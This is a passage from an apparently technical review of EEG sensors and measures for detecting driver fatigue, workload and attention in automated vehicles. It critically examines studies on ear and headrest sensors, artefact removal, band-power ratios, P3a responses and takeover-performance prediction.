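*Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a much smaller sensor could detect the same changes as a cap. The sensor is a grid of ten electrodes printed on a flexible sheet, which sticks to the skin around the ear and on the forehead. It avoids the hair but still needs gel. Software combines the voltages between pairs of grid electrodes to estimate what an electrode at a site such as P4 would have recorded.

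In a driving simulator, 28 people wore both the grid and a 24-channel gel cap while driving along a dark road at 80 km/h for two hours. They steered for one hour and supervised automated steering for the other, as a Level 2 driver does. The researchers compared band power across the six ten-minute periods of each hour. Rises in power in the measured bands often accompany fatigue, though their meaning depends on the situation.

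| Band and sensor | Automated minus manual | Last period minus first | Earliest period with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, cap | 1.91 dB | 1.33 dB | 10–20 minutes |
| Alpha, grid | 1.24 dB | 1.02 dB | 20–30 minutes |
| Beta, cap | 0.69 dB | 0.65 dB | 20–30 minutes |
| Beta, grid | 1.18 dB | 0.73 dB | 20–30 minutes |
| Theta, cap | 0.55 dB | 1.09 dB | 10–20 minutes |
| Theta, grid | 1.14 dB | 0.79 dB | 30–40 minutes |

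All the differences in the table are statistically significant. A rise of 1.91 decibels means 55% more power, and a rise of 1.24 decibels means 33% more. Both sensors detected higher power under automation and a rise over time in all three bands, but the grid detected the rises in alpha and theta later. Only the grid showed theta changing differently over time in the two kinds of driving. Sensor placement may explain this, since the grid's frontal channel was low on the forehead and the cap's was further back, at Fz.

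Recording from the forehead also makes the theta measurements less certain, because the forehead is close to the eyes and the voltage from a blink is partly in the theta range. Participants' eyes were also closed for more of the time under automation and later in the drive. Scanlon and colleagues used software to remove blinks but could not rule out that some remained, so part of the rise in theta may have come from the eyelids. They consider alpha and beta largely unaffected.

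The small sensor was also more fragile. The researchers kept impedances below 15 kΩ and inspected the signals, but noise or disconnection still made the grid's forehead channel unusable in six people, leaving 21 people for the theta and beta analyses. The cap also had bad channels, but software could estimate their signals from neighbouring electrodes. The grid's electrodes are too few and too far apart for this. In a car, losing one electrode of a ten-electrode sensor could mean losing a whole measure for the rest of the journey.

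These results are averages over people and ten-minute periods. They show that the grid follows the same trends as the cap, but not that either could identify an individual tired driver. Scanlon and colleagues also planned to compare the brain's responses to badly parked cars at the roadside, but dropped that analysis after finding no significant differences between automated and manual driving or over time.

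### Sensors in the ear and in the headrest

Earpieces are more discreet than a cap, and many people already wear something similar. *Wireless ear EEG to monitor drowsiness* (Kaveh, Schwendeman and colleagues, 2024) describes earpieces in three sizes, with gold-plated dry electrodes that press gently outwards against the ear canal and need no skin preparation. Nine people wore the earpieces for a total of 35 hours while doing tasks designed to make them drowsy. A classifier trained on the other participants detected drowsiness in a new person with 93.3% accuracy. Nobody was driving, and the classification took place after the recording.

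Yan and Xu (2026), in *Recent Progress in In-Ear EEG Technology and Its Emerging Real-World Applications*, report that the EEG signal in the ear is between a fifth and a half as strong as on the scalp. It comes mainly from the side and underside of the brain, so an earpiece is poorly suited to measuring frontal activity at Fz. Sweat and pressure-induced skin swelling also make the contact drift over hours. Sleepiness is the most promising target, and *In-ear EEG wearables for brain activity assessment and cognitive rehabilitation* describes sleep and vigilance monitoring as the most mature use of ear-EEG.

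An earpiece also records eye movements and jaw muscle activity. Kaveh and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it may be one for detecting drowsiness. But if slow eye movements account for much of the earpiece's accuracy, a camera pointed at the driver's face might work as well without an earpiece.

A sensor in the headrest would require nothing from the driver. *A Comprehensive Review of Unobtrusive Biosensing in Intelligent Vehicles* lists headrest and ceiling sensors among the emerging options. *Advanced e-Call Support Based on Non-Intrusive Driver Condition Monitoring* describes a prototype whose developers report picking up EEG from up to 10 cm away and recognising states such as relaxation and stress with 96.75% accuracy.

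There are physical reasons to doubt that range. A contactless electrode and the head act like plates of a capacitor, and in the simplest model the coupling between them is inversely proportional to distance, so at 10 cm it is a hundredth of what it is at 1 mm. Nodding changes the coupling and therefore the recorded voltage, quite possibly by more than the brain's whole signal. A high recognition rate does not prove that the electrodes are picking up brain activity, since relaxed and stressed people also move differently and the system could be recognizing the movement. A driver who leans forward to type also moves away from the electrodes in the headrest.

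### Recordings on the road

Wang and colleagues recorded EEG from ten people in cars on real roads, using one of their semi-dry electrodes at O1. They made four five-minute recordings an hour apart, from 14:00 to 17:00, and drivers rated their own sleepiness each time. A classifier sorted short stretches of EEG into awake, mildly fatigued and severely fatigued.

The classifier averaged 83.3% accuracy on the road, compared with about 89% in a simulator. Its recognition of mild fatigue, the middle category, fell further, from 88% in the simulator to 72% on the road. A car would most need to detect mild fatigue, since there is still time to act on it before a planned handover. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because real drivers move their heads to watch traffic, while people in a simulator look at a screen.

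*An Identification Method for Road Hypnosis Based on XGBoost-HMM* also used EEG recorded in a test vehicle, together with eye movements. Road hypnosis is a trance-like inattention that can set in on monotonous roads. Recording EEG in a moving car is therefore possible, but these experiments studied fatigue and inattention, not handovers, and a driver who is steering moves differently from one who is eating while the car steers.

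### Artefacts and how to remove them

The artefacts that matter most in a car resemble the measures researchers want. The front of the eye is electrically positive relative to the back, so a blink produces a large, slow wave across the forehead that adds to theta power. Talking, chewing or holding the head turned tenses the jaw and neck muscles, which can add to beta power for minutes at a time. Turning the head also pulls on cables and slides electrodes over the skin, which causes sudden steps and slow drifts in the signal.

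Road vibration may be the most deceptive source of artifacts. A car's wheels typically bounce against the road about 10 to 15 times a second, which overlaps the alpha range. If that vibration shakes an electrode or a cable, a rough road could produce a signal that resembles the alpha activity of a relaxed driver. An accelerometer on the headset would help to detect this, because the false alpha would rise and fall with the shaking.

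Cleaning starts with a band-pass filter, which keeps only frequencies within a chosen range. Scanlon and colleagues kept 1 to 40 Hz, which removes slow drifts and higher-frequency interference, including the 50 Hz hum of mains-powered laboratory equipment. The filter cannot remove blinks from the theta band or muscle activity from the beta band, because the artefacts and the brain signals share those frequencies.

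Independent component analysis (ICA) separates them by their pattern across the head instead. It treats the recorded channels x as a mixture of hidden sources s, and looks for a matrix W that undoes the mixing:

$$x(t) = A\,s(t), \qquad \hat{s}(t) = W\,x(t)$$

Each column of A describes how strongly one source reaches each electrode. A is unknown, so the algorithm adjusts W until the estimated sources ŝ are as statistically independent of one another as possible. Suppose a blink adds 100 microvolts at the forehead and 5 at the back of the head. ICA should find one source with this 20-to-1 pattern and a brief, large wave at every blink. A researcher recognises this source as the blink, sets it to zero and converts the remaining sources back into channels. This removes the blink and keeps most of the theta from the brain.

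Standard ICA can separate no more sources than there are channels, so a sensor with a few electrodes can separate only a few sources. Wang and colleagues report using ICA to remove eye and muscle activity from a single-channel recording, but they do not explain how. ICA also requires the mixing to stay constant. If a head turn makes the cap slide by a centimetre, the mixing matrix A changes, and the unmixing matrix W learned before the turn no longer fits.

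Even several filtering methods together can leave artefacts in the EEG. *Driving Attention State Detection Based on GRU-EEGNet* used a simulated road with many bends and slopes, and could not completely filter out the artefacts from steering and pedal movements. In automated driving, the driver does not make these movements until the takeover.

Most published results also rely on cleaning the data after the drive, which gives researchers advantages that a live system lacks. They can inspect the components before choosing which to remove, and they can estimate W from the whole recording, including data from after the moment in question. They can also discard bad stretches, as Scanlon and colleagues did with ten-second segments in which the voltage swung by more than 200 microvolts. A car that discards the ten seconds before a takeover request has no current estimate of the driver's state.

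Filters have the same problem. A filter applied after the drive can use samples from before and after each moment, but a live filter has to wait for the later samples. A symmetrical filter 3 seconds long therefore delays the signal by 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 42 metres. Other filters delay the signal less but distort the timing of the waves, which matters when measuring the brain's response to a single event.

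Some cleaning methods can run live, including artifact subspace reconstruction, which Scanlon and colleagues used after the drive. The software first measures how large each pattern of activity across the electrodes normally gets in a clean stretch of recording. It then checks the signal in a short moving window, removes any pattern that grows far beyond its normal size, and fills the gap using the rest of the signal. This requires several channels and a clean stretch of recording, which a driver could provide by sitting still for a minute before setting off. The method may miss an artefact that was already present in that minute, such as a constantly clenched jaw.

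Researchers can measure how much a result depends on later data and manual inspection by replaying the recorded drives through the software one sample at a time. Every step, from filtering to choosing components, then has to work without either.

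## Turning the signal into measures of attention, workload and sleepiness

A cleaned EEG recording is a list of voltages, several hundred a second from each electrode, which software has to turn into a few numbers that describe the driver. Band power describes a state that lasts for seconds or minutes, such as sleepiness, while the brain's response to a single event can show whether the driver has noticed a sound or a hazard. Neither measure is specific to one mental state. For example, one widely used band-power ratio can give the same value for a driver who is working hard and one who is nearly asleep.

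### From voltages to relative band power

*Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), a simulator study of tired drivers, used a standard procedure to calculate the power in each frequency band. The software cuts the recording into two-second windows, each overlapping the one before by half. At 250 samples a second, a 30-second stretch gives 29 windows of 500 samples. The software fades each window in and out, because abrupt edges would add false frequencies. A fast Fourier transform then calculates the power at each frequency, in steps of 0.5 Hz. The software averages the spectra of all the windows and adds up the power within each band.

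For a random signal, the power measured at one frequency in a single window is typically off by about as much as the true value itself. Averaging 15 separate windows cuts this error to about a quarter, and overlapping windows do slightly better. But a 30-second average reflects the driver's state about 15 seconds earlier, and a car at 100 km/h travels 417 metres in that time. This delay hardly matters for sleepiness, which builds up over many minutes, but it matters a great deal if the driver has just picked up a tablet.

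The next step is to divide the power in each band by the total, which gives relative band power. For theta, with a total that runs from 0.5 to 30 Hz:

$$R_\theta = \frac{P_{4\text{–}8}}{P_{0.5\text{–}30}}$$

If a poor contact halves every voltage, the power in every band falls to a quarter, but each band's share of the total power stays the same. But a rise in one band lowers the shares of the others, even if their power has not changed. For example, if theta contributes 24 units of power, alpha 30 and everything else 46, doubling alpha to 60 lowers theta's share from 0.24 to 0.18.

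The last step is to compare the driver with their own baseline, since people differ widely in how much alpha and theta they produce at rest. One way is to count how many standard deviations the current reading lies from the baseline average:

$$z = \frac{R_{\text{now}} - \bar{R}_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

If a driver's alpha share averages 0.30 in the baseline with a standard deviation of 0.03, a reading of 0.36 gives z = 2, which is unusually high for that driver. The same reading would be average for a driver whose baseline mean is 0.36.

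The baseline has to be recorded when the driver is normally alert. If the driver is already sleepy on setting off, later sleepiness will look normal. Coffee can cause the opposite error. *The Caffeinated Brain Part 3*, a review of caffeine's effects on waking EEG, relates the changes in theta after caffeine mainly to reduced sleepiness. A baseline recorded soon after a coffee may therefore be unusually low in theta, and a driver who has only returned to normal will seem to be getting sleepy.

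### Two ratios and what they assume

Early workload studies found that as a task gets harder, theta rises over the middle of the frontal cortex and alpha falls over the parietal cortex. Dividing one by the other combines both changes in a single number, the theta/alpha ratio, which some researchers call the task load index:

$$\text{theta/alpha ratio} = \frac{\theta_{Fz}}{\alpha_{Pz}}$$

According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, one later study found this ratio more sensitive to workload than theta or alpha alone. Other studies found no link between workload and either band. The effect also depends on the task. In one experiment, a heavier load lowered alpha but left theta unchanged while people memorised items, and raised theta but left alpha unchanged while they recognised them. A threshold that works for a driver reading a report may therefore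 fail for one playing a memory game.

The engagement index uses beta as well, with each band pooled over four sites (Cz, P3, Pz and P4):

$$\text{engagement index} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha + \theta}$$

Pope and colleagues used this index in their tracking task. It is based on the assumption that beta rises when people are mentally active, and that alpha and theta rise when they are not. The theta/alpha ratio is based on the opposite assumption about theta, though the two indices use theta recorded at different sites.

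*The Application of Electroencephalogram in Driving Safety* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists four formulas from fatigue research whose values increased with fatigue in one experiment: (θ + α)/β, α/β, (θ + α)/(α + β) and θ/β. The first is the reciprocal of the engagement index, so if a car calculated both from the same electrodes, low engagement and high fatigue would count as one piece of evidence, not two.

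### When effort and drowsiness give the same ratio

The table shows made-up readings for one driver in three states. For simplicity, the engagement index uses the same theta and alpha shares as the ratio, although a real system would measure the index's shares at the four pooled sites.

| State | Theta | Alpha | Theta/alpha ratio | Beta | Engagement index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
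| Demanding task | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Drowsy | 0.36 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The ratio nearly doubles in both the demanding task and the drowsy state. If the driver were falling asleep, a car that treated a ratio of 1.5 as high workload might switch off the driver's film and wait for the workload to fall. Looking at the bands separately does not distinguish the two states, because theta rises and alpha falls in both.

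Theta increases both in drowsiness after sleep loss and in alert mental control, which Snipes, Krugliakova and colleagues (2022) describe as near-opposite conditions in *The Theta Paradox*. Alpha is ambiguous too. It often increases as a relaxed person becomes drowsy, then fades as sleep approaches, so a driver who is falling asleep can pass through the same alpha level twice. Peng and colleagues' review includes a simulator experiment in which sleepy participants lost their alpha.

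Beta power and the engagement index both separate the two states in the table, but muscle activity can hide the difference. If the drowsy driver chews gum to stay awake, and this raises beta power from 0.12 to 0.30 of the original total, the engagement index becomes 0.30/0.60, or 0.50, the same as for the demanding task.

The frequency and location of theta may be a better guide. In *Assessing the effects of an 8-week mindfulness training program on neural oscillations*, theta was at about 6 Hz and strongest over the middle of the frontal cortex during focused attention, but at about 4 Hz and further back on the head during lapses of attention. A two-second window can separate those frequencies, but a forehead strip alone could not compare the front of the head with the back. The participants were meditating, and the researchers had not planned this analysis, so someone would have to repeat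 it with drivers.

Sensors other than EEG can also provide evidence of the driver's state. A camera can detect long eyelid closures, which point to drowsiness, and a tablet connected to the car can detect steady typing, which points to effort. The time since the driver last touched anything would also help. These signals cost less than an EEG headset, so a designer should check how much the EEG adds to them.

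### A ratio can change without a change in any rhythm

The names of the bands suggest that each contains a rhythm of its own. In fact, an EEG spectrum consists of a few peaks, which come from rhythms, on top of a background that falls steadily with frequency. Donoghue, Dominguez and Voytek (2020), in *Electrophysiological Frequency Band Ratio Measures Conflate Periodic and Aperiodic Neural Activity*, warn that ratios between bands mix the two. A simple model of the background is:

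$$S(f) = \frac{A}{f^{\chi}}$$

In a spectrum of the form A/f^χ, where f is frequency, A sets the height and χ the steepness. Raising χ from 1 to 1.5 increases the theta/alpha ratio by 35%, even if the signal contains neither a theta rhythm nor an alpha rhythm. The power from 4 to 8 Hz goes from 1.43 to 1.92 times the power from 8 to 13 Hz.

This is a practical problem because the background changes with the states that the ratio is supposed to measure. *A Systematic Review of Aperiodic Neural Activity in Clinical Investigations* cites work showing that the background varies between sleep and waking and during mental tasks. Software can fit a curve to the background and measure only how far each peak rises above it. That fit needs a smooth spectrum, which requires a longer recording and so adds delay.

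### What changes when the car drives

*Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) compared levels of automation in a real car. On a test track near Stuttgart, 23 adults with no experience of automated cars each made three 17-minute drives in a prototype Volkswagen Golf. They drove manually in one, supervised the car at Level 2 in another and rode at Level 3 in a third, in an order that varied between participants. The car went round a two-kilometre loop at 50 km/h on the straights and 20 km/h in the bends.

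Participants rated their workload about 0.7 standard deviations lower at Level 3 than in manual driving, and about 0.5 lower than at Level 2. They also rated themselves 0.8 points sleepier at Level 3 than in manual driving, on a nine-point scale. At Fz, theta's share of the power was 0.013 lower at Level 3 than in manual driving, which Figalová and colleagues interpret as lower workload. Alpha's share was 0.028 higher, which they interpret as fatigue and drowsiness.

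These EEG differences are statistically significant but very small. The effect sizes imply that alpha shares varied between people with a standard deviation of about 0.07, more than twice the effect of automation. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, a program that used only the alpha share to classify someone it had no earlier data on as driving manually or riding at Level 3 would be right only about 58% of the time. Comparing each person with their own baseline would remove much of this variation.

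The rise in alpha's share may also explain part of the drop in theta's. Suppose theta made up 0.25 of the power and alpha 0.15 in manual driving. If alpha then increased enough to raise its share by 0.028, and nothing else changed, theta's share would fall by about 0.008, more than half of the reported drop. Absolute band power would show whether theta itself had fallen.

Zhang and colleagues put 48 people in a driving simulator for an hour, in four groups of 12. Two groups drove manually and two rode in automated mode, either on a straight, empty motorway or through towns, tunnels and bends. The sessions took place in the morning, after a full night's sleep and 24 hours without coffee, tea or alcohol. About once a minute, a picture appeared at the side of the screen, and participants had to press the brake.

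In the first ten minutes, people in automated mode reacted as quickly as manual drivers. In minutes 30 to 40 they averaged 1.77 seconds, against 1.41 for manual drivers, and responded correctly to 81% of the pictures, against 93%. The differences in minutes 50 to 60 were similar. On the monotonous road, Zhang and colleagues also found more parietal alpha in automated mode than in manual driving during both later periods. They conclude that passive fatigue, tiredness from having too little to do, sets in after about 40 minutes.

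The alpha results are less consistent than that conclusion suggests. Zhang and colleagues found a significant difference in minutes 30 to 40, none in minutes 40 to 50 and one again in minutes 50 to 60. They print the same test result (F = 4.651, p = 0.038) for all six periods, including the four they call non-significant. They also report a smaller effect size for minutes 50 to 60 than for minutes 40 to 50. At least some of these figures must be misprints, so readers cannot check when the rise began. Drivers also stopped every ten minutes to fill in a questionnaire, which may have made them more alert.

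Other measures put the onset of fatigue at different times. Zhang and colleagues cite studies that put it at about 42 minutes based on eye movements and at 15 to 35 minutes based on facial expressions. In Scanlon and colleagues' two-hour experiment, alpha activity recorded with a cap had already risen in the second ten minutes. A car should therefore not assume that drivers become tired after a fixed time.

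### A threshold for fatigue

Zhang and colleagues also looked for an alpha level that would separate fatigued drivers from alert ones. For every possible threshold, they calculated sensitivity, the share of fatigued drivers above it, and specificity, the share of alert drivers below it. They chose the threshold with the highest sum of the two, an alpha power of 0.000852, which gave a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The area under the curve of sensitivity against the false alarm rate was 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

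However, Zhang and colleagues did not establish which drivers were fatigued. They counted everyone in automated mode on the monotonous road as fatigued in minutes 30 to 40 and 50 to 60, and everyone driving manually on that road as awake. The threshold therefore separates automated from manual driving, which also differ in how much people move their arms and feet. The experiment did not test whether the threshold can separate tired from alert people who are all riding in automated mode, which is what a car has to do.

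The percentages are probably also too high, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and measured its accuracy on the same recordings. They write that alpha power was mostly between 0.0013 and 0.0025. If those figures are on the same scale as the threshold, nearly every driver would exceed it.

Even if the percentages held for new drivers, most alarms could be false. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 drivers are fatigued. The system would detect 90 of them, but it would also flag 270 of the 900 alert drivers. Only a quarter of the 360 flagged drivers would be fatigued.

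### Does more alpha mean less attention?

Both experiments treat higher alpha as a sign that the driver is disengaged. *Neural signatures of engagement in driving* (Li, Kambara and Koike, 2025) reports a result that appears to contradict this. Eleven people drove several laps of the Monza circuit in a racing simulator. After a rest of five to ten minutes, they watched a replay of their own drive with their hands on their knees. The screen showed the same scenes both times, so the conditions differed in what people did.

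Li and colleagues report more alpha over the visual cortex, at the back of the head, when people were driving than during the replay (p = 0.001 on straights and p < 0.001 in bends). If alpha were simply a sign of inattention, the replay should have produced more of it. They explain the result with a theory that alpha suppresses input the brain does not need. Under this theory, a racing driver concentrating on the next bend would produce more alpha because the brain is filtering out the rest of the scene.

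Li and colleagues call the alpha result a trend because they had not planned it as a main test and did not correct it for the number of tests they ran. Participants always drove first and watched the replay second, but growing tiredness does not explain the result, since it would normally have raised alpha during the replay. Differences in where people looked might explain it, and the study had no eye tracker to check for them.

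The calculation raises a more serious doubt. As Li and colleagues describe it, they subtracted the brain activity during the replay from the activity during driving, filtered the difference, squared it to obtain its power, and tested whether the result was greater than zero. A square is never negative, so a signal of 1 during driving and 3 during the replay would give a difference of −2 and a square of 4, which would count as more power during driving. If they did carry out the steps in that order, the test could not show which condition had more alpha. The same problem would affect their finding of more frontal theta during driving, which they consider highly robust.

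Their account of alpha is also inconsistent. When they explain how a classifier distinguished the conditions, they say occipital alpha was suppressed during driving and elevated during the harder parts of the replay, which is the usual pattern and agrees with Scanlon and colleagues' results.

Li and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence against the common interpretation of alpha, but the theory they use to explain their results is still a reason for caution. If alpha can increase because the brain is shutting out unwanted input, a driver absorbed in a phone call might produce a lot of it. That driver would be mentally busy but inattentive to the road, so waking them up would not help. A slow rise in alpha over tens of minutes, together with slower reactions, is better evidence of fatigue than a single high reading.

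The classifier also showed how much these patterns vary between people. With training data from the same participants, it sorted recordings into four conditions (driving or watching, on straights or in bends) with 89.9% accuracy, against 25% by chance. When tested on people whose data it had not been trained on, it only had to distinguish driving from watching, and its accuracy averaged 69.2%, against 50% by chance, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points between people. Choosing different EEG features raised the average to 72.8% but reduced the share of driving correctly recognised from 72.5% to 54.6%.

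### Using unexpected sounds to probe attention

A car could play a sound and measure the brain's response instead of waiting for a slow change in band power. In the passive oddball task, a person is told to ignore a series of sounds, which are identical beeps except for an occasional different beep or unexpected sound, such as laughter or a helicopter. An unexpected sound still draws some attention, which produces the P3a, a positive wave over the front and centre of the head about 300 milliseconds later.

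The usual interpretation is that attention is limited, so if the main task uses most of it, little remains for the sound and the P3a is small. A large P3a should therefore indicate spare attention. Earlier simulator studies fitted this account, as the P3a was largest in a stationary car, smaller in automated driving and smallest in manual driving.

In *From Driver to Supervisor*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) expected the P3a to be larger at Level 3 than in manual driving. They tested 30 people on the Stuttgart track, apparently in the same experiment as the band-power study, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Participants heard 630 sounds through headphones in each 17-minute drive, 90 of them unexpected. The researchers averaged the responses to the unexpected sounds, subtracted the average response to the common beep, and measured the difference at about 350 milliseconds.

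| | Manual | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3a | 1.44 µV | 1.05 µV | 0.92 µV |
| Participants' rating of mental demand | 6.8 | 7.4 | 3.8 |

The P3a was significantly smaller at both levels of automation than in manual driving, the opposite of what the researchers expected. At Level 3, participants found the drive least demanding, yet their brains responded least to the sounds.

Figalová and colleagues offer two explanations. People may withdraw attention from their surroundings when they no longer steer, because outside sounds matter less to them. Or supervising an unfamiliar car may use up attention that would otherwise go to the sounds. At Level 3, the low ratings of mental demand fit the first explanation better, although people can misjudge how hard they are working. The excitement of a first automated ride might also have distracted participants.

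Sleepiness could also explain a small P3a, since participants in the band-power study rated themselves sleepier at Level 3. A driver with a small P3a could therefore be busy, uninterested or sleepy. Like the theta/alpha ratio, the P3a would need support from another signal before it could be used to determine the car's response.

The difference in P3a between manual driving and Level 3 is also too small to measure quickly in one driver. It averaged about half a microvolt. If the background activity measures 20 microvolts, averaging 90 responses, which took a whole drive to collect, reduces it to about 2 microvolts, still four times the difference. Comparing groups is possible because averaging over 30 people reduces the noise further.

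### Detecting a response to a hazard

Unexpected events in traffic matter more to a driver than the sound of a helicopter in headphones. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tried to detect when a passenger perceives a hazard. They recruited 15 people and obtained usable data from 11. Over four days, each participant wore a 64-channel gel cap and watched 16 simulated drives of about 15 minutes each. Each drive contained 25 events, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. In some events, the other road user did nothing dangerous.

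When a car cut in, the averaged EEG showed a positive wave over the back of the head after 200 to 300 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues identify this wave as a P300. It was absent when the car stayed in its lane. The response to a pedestrian came after about 300 milliseconds if they stepped out from the right, and after about 400 milliseconds if they came from the left, where they were harder to see.

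Yang and colleagues then trained a neural network on individual events. In risk prediction, the task was to detect whether another road user was close ahead, using EEG from 2 to 0.5 seconds before the event. In danger identification, the task was to detect whether something dangerous was happening, using EEG from 0.2 seconds before the event began to 1 second after. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for the two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%.

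| Task | Test data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Risk prediction | Same person | 95.3% |
| Danger identification | Same person | 85.0% |
| Danger identification | Same person on another day | 77.0% |
| Danger identification | New person | 64.9% |

Yang and colleagues labelled a situation risky whenever another road user was close ahead, even if that road user then did nothing dangerous, and compared these situations with stretches of road that had nobody nearby. The network may therefore have detected that the participant was looking at a vehicle or a pedestrian, and an automated car's own sensors would normally detect those road users anyway. The 95.3% does not mean that the network could foresee accidents.

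Danger identification is harder, and its accuracy was lower on another day and lower still with a new person. The network computes its result in 11 milliseconds, but it first needs a full second of EEG after the event begins, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres. The participants sat still in a quiet room, and Yang and colleagues expect vibration and head movements in a real car to weaken the signal.

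For a handover, the lack of an EEG response might be more useful than a response. If the car's sensors detect a vehicle cutting in and the driver's EEG shows no response, the driver may not have seen it, and the car could start braking or give a stronger warning. However, one missing response would be weak evidence, because the balanced accuracy for a new person is 64.9%. Yang and colleagues did not test this use, because they instructed all participants to watch the traffic. Testing it would require repeating the experiment with participants who are sometimes looking at a tablet when the vehicle cuts in.

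## Predicting how well a driver will take over

An EEG measure is useful for timing a handover only if the driver state it tracks substantially affects the takeover. Two experiments tested the link between EEG and takeovers and reached opposite results. Van Miltenburg, Lemmers and colleagues (2022), in *Can EEG Measurements be Used to Estimate the Performance of Taking over Control*, found no relation between band power and reaction time. Huang and Zhang (2024), in *EEG-Based Prediction of Driver Takeover Performance*, predicted takeover quality with 84.2% accuracy from EEG recorded before the request. This result would strongly support the method if it held for drivers whose data were not used to build the model, but the paper does not show whether it does.

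### EEG that detects a game but not a slow reaction

Van Miltenburg and colleagues put 23 people in a simulated automated car in city traffic. Participants either had nothing else to do or played an easier or harder version of the computer game Snake on a laptop beside the screen. From time to time, a stalled car appeared and the system issued a takeover request. If the stalled car was in their own lane, participants had to brake, with a time budget of about 3 seconds at 50 km/h. If it was in the other lane, they could ignore it.

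Average reaction time, from the warning sound to the first braking, was 1.18 seconds without the game, 1.34 with the easier version and 1.41 with the harder one. The researchers also calculated theta, alpha and beta power over six periods before each event, from the last 10 seconds to the last 110. Power in all three bands differed between the conditions, most clearly over the last 50 seconds. But none of the 18 combinations of band and period was related to reaction time. The researchers had some reason to expect a relation. Zhang, Chavarriaga and colleagues point out in *Brain Correlates of Lane Changing Reaction Time in Simulated Driving* that laboratory studies had linked activity in frontal and parietal areas to reaction time in simple tasks.

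The two findings are compatible because both effects of the game were small. With differences between people set aside, the game accounted for about 5% of the variation in reaction time and at most 9% of the variation in band power. The corresponding correlations are the square roots, 0.22 and 0.30. If EEG and reaction time were connected only because the game affected both, the correlation between them would be at most:

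$$0.22 \times 0.30 \approx 0.07$$

An experiment would need about 1,800 takeovers to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small. The published statistics imply that this experiment had roughly 250 reaction times, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.2. The result is therefore evidence against a strong link but cannot rule out a weak one.

Other body signals also seem to be related to takeovers indirectly, and each intermediate step weakens the prediction. In an experiment with 42 drivers and no EEG, *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that heart, breathing, skin and eye measures were related to takeover quality through drivers' workload and trust in the automation.

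A car can detect without EEG that the driver is playing a game, so EEG adds information only if it separates good from poor takeovers among drivers doing the same thing.

The experiment has weaknesses that affect both findings. Van Miltenburg and colleagues did not randomise the order of the conditions, so the EEG differences may partly come from the passage of time. They consider growing boredom an unlikely explanation for the changes in alpha, because theta indicated rising mental effort. But theta also rises with drowsiness, so it does not rule out boredom. Participants also had at least six events in each condition within about an hour, which gave them good reason to expect the next request. There may therefore have been few very slow responses, which are the most important ones to predict.

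The experiment also did not include sleeping drivers, whose state differs far more from normal alertness. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving during sleep inertia* (2025), a takeover request woke each of 24 participants from EEG-verified sleep in at least one drive. The mean takeover time in that experiment was 16.4 seconds, but this was measured until the participant switched off the automation, which is later than the first braking. EEG may well predict slow takeovers by distinguishing sleeping drivers from awake ones, even if it cannot rank awake, busy drivers by takeover speed.

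### An accuracy of 84%

Huang and Zhang used a handover much like the earlier example of the broken-down vehicle. The simulated car drove at 100 km/h while participants typed Chinese characters on a tablet, and the request to take over usually came about 10 seconds before the obstacle. Each participant took over eight times, facing each of four hazards (a broken-down vehicle, roadworks, a pedestrian and a landslide) once on a straight road and once in a sharp bend. The researchers recruited 72 young adults (mean age 22.6) and obtained usable data from 69.

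Three trained raters scored videos of the takeovers on Naujoks and colleagues' 10-point controllability scale. Huang and Zhang classed 199 takeovers as good (scores of 1 to 3), 206 as medium (4 to 6) and 108 as poor (7 to 10). Because every driver had the same typing task, a model could not predict takeover quality just by detecting that a driver was busy.

The researchers cut the 20 seconds of EEG before each request into three-second windows that started one second apart. For each of 30 electrodes, they measured the strength of four frequency bands in two ways, which gave 240 numbers per window. They then added a coarser copy of each number by sorting the values into 36 bins, and kept the most useful 130 of the resulting 480 features. The best of five types of model was LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

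Huang and Zhang tested the models by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They ran the whole procedure 43 times with different random seeds, the numbers that start the software's random choices. LightGBM's average accuracy was 83.5%, and the 84.2% in their summary is from the best seed.

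Labelling every takeover "medium" would be correct for 206 of the 513, or 40%, so the model appears to do far better than guessing. It did worst on poor takeovers, which matter most, classifying 68.9% of them correctly. At that rate it would miss about 34 of the 108. The published averages imply that it classified about 88% of the good and medium takeovers correctly.

The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 0.4 percentage points, so the result hardly depends on how the software shuffles these 69 drivers' data. This figure doesn't measure how much accuracy would change with 69 different drivers.

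### How overlapping windows can inflate accuracy

Twenty seconds of EEG contain 18 three-second windows, each starting one second after the previous one. Neighbouring windows therefore share two of their three seconds, and all 18 have the same rating because they come before the same takeover. Huang and Zhang do not state whether they kept all the windows from one takeover, or from one driver, together when they split the data into training and test sets.

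If the software assigned each window to one of the five parts at random, the chance that a test window in the middle of the 20 seconds had both neighbours in the test part too would be about 1/5 × 1/5, or 4%. In the other 96% of cases, the training data would contain at least one neighbour that shares two thirds of the test window's signal and has the same rating. The model could then copy the rating from that neighbour without learning anything about readiness. Researchers call this data leakage, because information about the correct answers has passed from the test data into the training data.

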